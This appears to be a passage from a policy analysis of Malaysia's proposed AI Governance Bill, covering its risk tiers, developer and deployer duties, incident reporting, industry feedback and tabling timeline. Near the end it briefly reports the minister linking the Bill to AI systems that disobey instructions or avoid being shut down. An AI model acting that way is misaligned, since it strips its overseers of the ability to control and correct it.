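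### From announcement to consultation

On 8 October 2025 Gobind told the Dewan Rakyat that the government was drafting a law on the responsible use of AI (The Star, *Government drafting AI law to govern responsible use, says Gobind*). The law would define AI-related harms and require companies to report incidents (Abu Bakar, *Malaysia preparing risk-based AI law to address rising harms, minister says*, 2025). Gobind's ministry aimed to table it in late 2026 (The Star, *Digital Ministry targets tabling AI law late next year*, 2025).

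Reports of Gobind's answers in Parliament on 24 November 2025 differ on how close the bill was to completion. According to The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025), the drafting was almost done. According to Bernama's *AI Legislative Framework To Be Presented To Cabinet In June 2026* (2025), he hoped to present a framework to the Cabinet in June 2026, including the structure of the law and the agencies that would enforce it. Later evidence fits Bernama's account better, since eight months after his answers BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, thanked NAIO for consulting "at the pre-drafting stage".

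NAIO issued its consultation paper on 10 July 2026 and gave the public three weeks to respond. The paper sets out policy rather than draft clauses, so much of it could still change.

### What NAIO proposed

The Bill would cover AI systems that companies sell, build or use in Malaysia, and systems hosted abroad if the organisation using them is established in Malaysia. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim (2026), it would exempt personal use and systems that serve only national defence or security. Neither exemption is for small companies.

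Duties would fall on developers and deployers, and one organisation can be both. A developer shapes what a system can do by training, adapting or later modifying it. A deployer decides where and how to use it.

How much they would have to do depends on the risk of four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty, and breach of any written law. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes three tiers:

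- **Unacceptable risk:** someone develops or deploys the system intending to cause harm. The Bill would ban it.
- **High risk:** nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it. Developers and deployers would have to assess and reduce the risk, keep documents, set up internal controls, arrange human oversight and monitor the system.
- **Low risk:** the system shows no foreseeable material harm. Only lighter, baseline responsibilities would apply.

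The EU AI Act, which Azalina had suggested studying, also uses tiers, but it lists specific banned practices and high-risk uses. NAIO's wording is much more open-ended. Read literally, it might make a chatbot that writes advertisements high-risk, because the chatbot could break consumer law. But NAIO would also weigh how likely, severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, which should keep most such tools out of the high-risk tier.

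At every tier, developers and deployers would have to give "due regard" to five principles, which means actively applying them in proportion to the risk. Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Introduce Statutory Duty Of Care For Implementing Parties* (2026) reported that the deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, had promised in January that the Bill would create a duty of care for those who develop and implement AI. That sounds stronger than "due regard". A duty of care normally means taking reasonable steps to avoid harming people, and a victim can sometimes sue over a breach. Neither law firm's summary of the July paper mentions such a duty. NAIO may have renamed or weakened it.

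A new central AI authority would maintain the risk framework, investigate incidents and issue directions to reduce risk. It could delegate powers to existing regulators in their own sectors. It would also run or oversee sandboxes, where companies could test AI systems under supervision before having to meet every requirement.

Neither firm's summary gives a fine or a prison term, even for systems in the banned tier. Gobind said in February that the authorities could act on negligence where people misused AI for fraud or where AI threatened national security, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry Drafting AI Governance Bill To Combat Deepfakes* (2026).

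### A hiring tool under the Bill

Suppose a Malaysian bank rents software from a company in Singapore to choose which job applicants to interview. The software runs on servers in Singapore, but the Bill would still cover it because the bank is established in Malaysia. The supplier is the developer and the bank is the deployer. If the bank retrained the software on records of its past recruits, it would become a developer too.

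The next step is to find the tier, but NAIO's plan is unclear on this. Access Partnership's *Malaysia’s proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026) lists employment among the likely high-risk areas that NAIO mentioned. But Malaysia has no general law against discrimination in private hiring, and the Constitution's guarantee of equality mainly binds the state. Software that unfairly passed over women might therefore cause none of the four harms. Rahmat Lim describes the list of harms as non-exhaustive, so the authority could perhaps add to it.

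If the authority treated the tool as high-risk, the supplier would have to assess it for bias and document the results. The supplier could do this by comparing acceptance rates, as MOSTI describes in the AIGE. The bank would have to ensure that someone could overrule the software, and keep monitoring its choices.

If an update halved the share of women the software selects, and a recruiter noticed before the bank rejected anyone, the bank or the supplier would still have to report it, because near misses count as incidents. The report would cover what happened, the harm it could have caused, the cause if known, and what the companies had done to contain and fix the problem. BSA notes that NAIO has not set a deadline for reporting or said how serious an incident must be before someone has to report it.

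If nobody noticed, a rejected applicant could complain to the authority, which could investigate and direct the bank to reduce the risk. Under the AIGE, she has no regulator to complain to. It is unclear whether the Bill would get her compensation.

### Chang's 2023 list

Chang's proposals from 2023 have ended up in several places. The middle column follows the two law firms' summaries of NAIO's paper.

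| Chang's proposal | NAIO's plan | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | One of the five principles | |
| Accountability | One of the five principles | |
| Data privacy | Partly, under data governance | Personal Data Protection Act |
| Cybersecurity | Partly, under safety and security | Cyber Security Act |
| Labels on AI-made content | None mentioned | Code under the Online Safety Act |
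| Severe penalties for AI-made falsehoods | None mentioned | Communications and Multimedia Act; Cybercrimes Bill for some deepfakes |
| Certification | Testing and assessments, but no certificate mentioned | |
| Public education | Training for officials, regulators and companies | CyberSecurity Malaysia's awareness programmes |
| Research and development | Sandboxes, but no funding mentioned | |

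The bill includes the four broad topics on Chang's list, though any AI law written since 2023 would probably include them. It does not include all of his more distinctive ideas.

Fahmi's ministry handled labelling. In July 2025 he said the government was considering compulsory labels under the Online Safety Act (The Star's *Govt considering mandatory 'AI generated' label under Online Safety Act, says Fahmi*, 2025). The communications regulator then wrote them into a code that took effect on 1 June 2026. According to Rahmat Lim's *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code* (2026), licensed online services must prominently label generated or manipulated media or take a more effective measure. Those that don't comply risk a penalty of up to RM10 million.

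The bill's labelling rule is much narrower than Chang's plan, since a shopkeeper who uses a chatbot to write a leaflet doesn't have to label it. It is also easier to enforce, because the regulator can check a limited number of services but not every leaflet.

Gobind has moved away from punishing AI-made falsehoods through the Bill. In February 2026 he spoke of the need to regulate AI-generated content. By 24 June he was telling the Dewan Rakyat that the government did not intend to regulate AI output directly and would focus on reducing risks beforehand, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026). He had said the separate Cybercrimes Bill would deal with malicious deepfakes and digital identity theft. Rights groups objected that several offences in that bill required no proof of malicious intent or serious harm, according to CADE Project's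 *ARTICLE 19, CIJ and Sinar Project raise rights concerns*. The "severe penalties" Chang proposed for spreading falsehoods could have drawn the same objection.

### The AIGE as law

By May 2025, Chang wanted to make the AIGE guidelines enforceable. NAIO's plan would do that only in part, because its five principles differ from the seven in MOSTI's guidelines.

The bill keeps MOSTI's principles of transparency and accountability almost unchanged. It turns reliability, safety and control into safety and security, and splits privacy and security between that principle and data governance. Human oversight moves from the pursuit of human benefit and happiness to a new principle of human dignity. The bill no longer mentions happiness, which is probably better because a court could not easily decide whether a company had given it due regard.

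The largest gap between the AIGE and the Bill is that fairness and inclusiveness no longer have their own principles. Baker McKenzie's summary mentions fairness only as something that depends on good data. But bias can also come from what a company tells its software to look for. If the bank's tool favoured applicants without career breaks, it could disadvantage women even if its records were accurate.

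Still, the order of events matches Chang's plan. Rahmat Lim presents the Bill as a move from MOSTI's voluntary guidelines to enforceable accountability, and NAIO published its proposal 22 months after the AIGE came out.

### Whether the law would limit innovation

Gobind wants to address the worry about innovation by regulating in proportion to risk. Low-risk systems would carry light duties, existing regulators would keep their roles, and companies could try out new products in a sandbox. This addresses Chang's concern about start-ups better than a promise of a balanced law. Baker McKenzie thinks the sandbox could particularly help small and medium-sized firms that lack the resources to deal with complex rules. However, a small company with a high-risk product would only postpone its compliance costs by using the sandbox.

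BSA, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, supported a risk-based law but wanted a narrower one. It objected to counting a breach of "any" written law as harm, because breaking the rules on buying office supplies could then count as much as breaking safety law. It asked for a closed list of high-risk uses and suggested decisions on jobs, credit and housing as examples. Such a list would cover the bank's hiring tool more clearly than NAIO's version does.

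BSA also wanted to drop the banned tier, arguing that existing law already covers intentional harm. If the tier stayed, BSA wanted developers of general-purpose AI to be protected when somebody else misused their systems. That protection is reasonable for a company with good safeguards, but blanket protection would also cover a company that did nothing to stop its image generator from making fake nude images of real people.

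BSA asked NAIO to require incident reports only for high-risk uses and to accept a single report when several laws required one. It also wanted at least 12 to 18 months to comply and another consultation on the bill's actual text.

Civil society groups' responses to the July paper do not appear to be public. In November 2025 Sinar Project (2025), a Malaysian group that campaigns for open government, had proposed an independent oversight body for AI safety and a registry of AI systems. NAIO's central authority partly meets the first proposal, though its independence would depend on who appoints and funds it. The planned repository of incident reports would record systems only after an incident or near miss, so it would not replace a registry.

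### Where the Bill stands

As of early December 2026, the government had not tabled the Bill. In February Gobind still expected to table it that year. On 10 September he said it would be tabled that quarter or, at the latest, in the first quarter of 2027 (The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027*, 2026). By October he was saying early 2027, a few months later than the original target.

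The Bill's contents were still growing in October, when the Digital Ministry said that developers of children's chatbots would have to carry out regular risk assessments and filter harmful content (The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry*, 2026). Later that month Gobind linked the Bill to AI systems that disobey instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. Chang had raised neither subject in 2023.

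On 24 November, Gobind was still telling Parliament what the Bill would do. Xinhua reported that the government would coordinate incident reporting under the Bill with the health ministry and the women, family and community development ministry, and that it was also developing an AI safety institute to research and test risks.

Anwar said on 25 November that the next general election had to take place before February 2028 and might come shortly before or after National Day, 31 August 2027, according to The Star's *GE16 likely 'before or after' National Day 2027, says PM Anwar* (2026). If Parliament dissolves before passing a bill, the bill lapses, as a tobacco control bill did in October 2022.

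Parliament would probably dissolve in July for an election at the end of August. If Gobind tables the Bill by March, both houses should have time to pass it. Another delay of a few months could leave the Bill to the next government, which would have to decide whether to reintroduce it.
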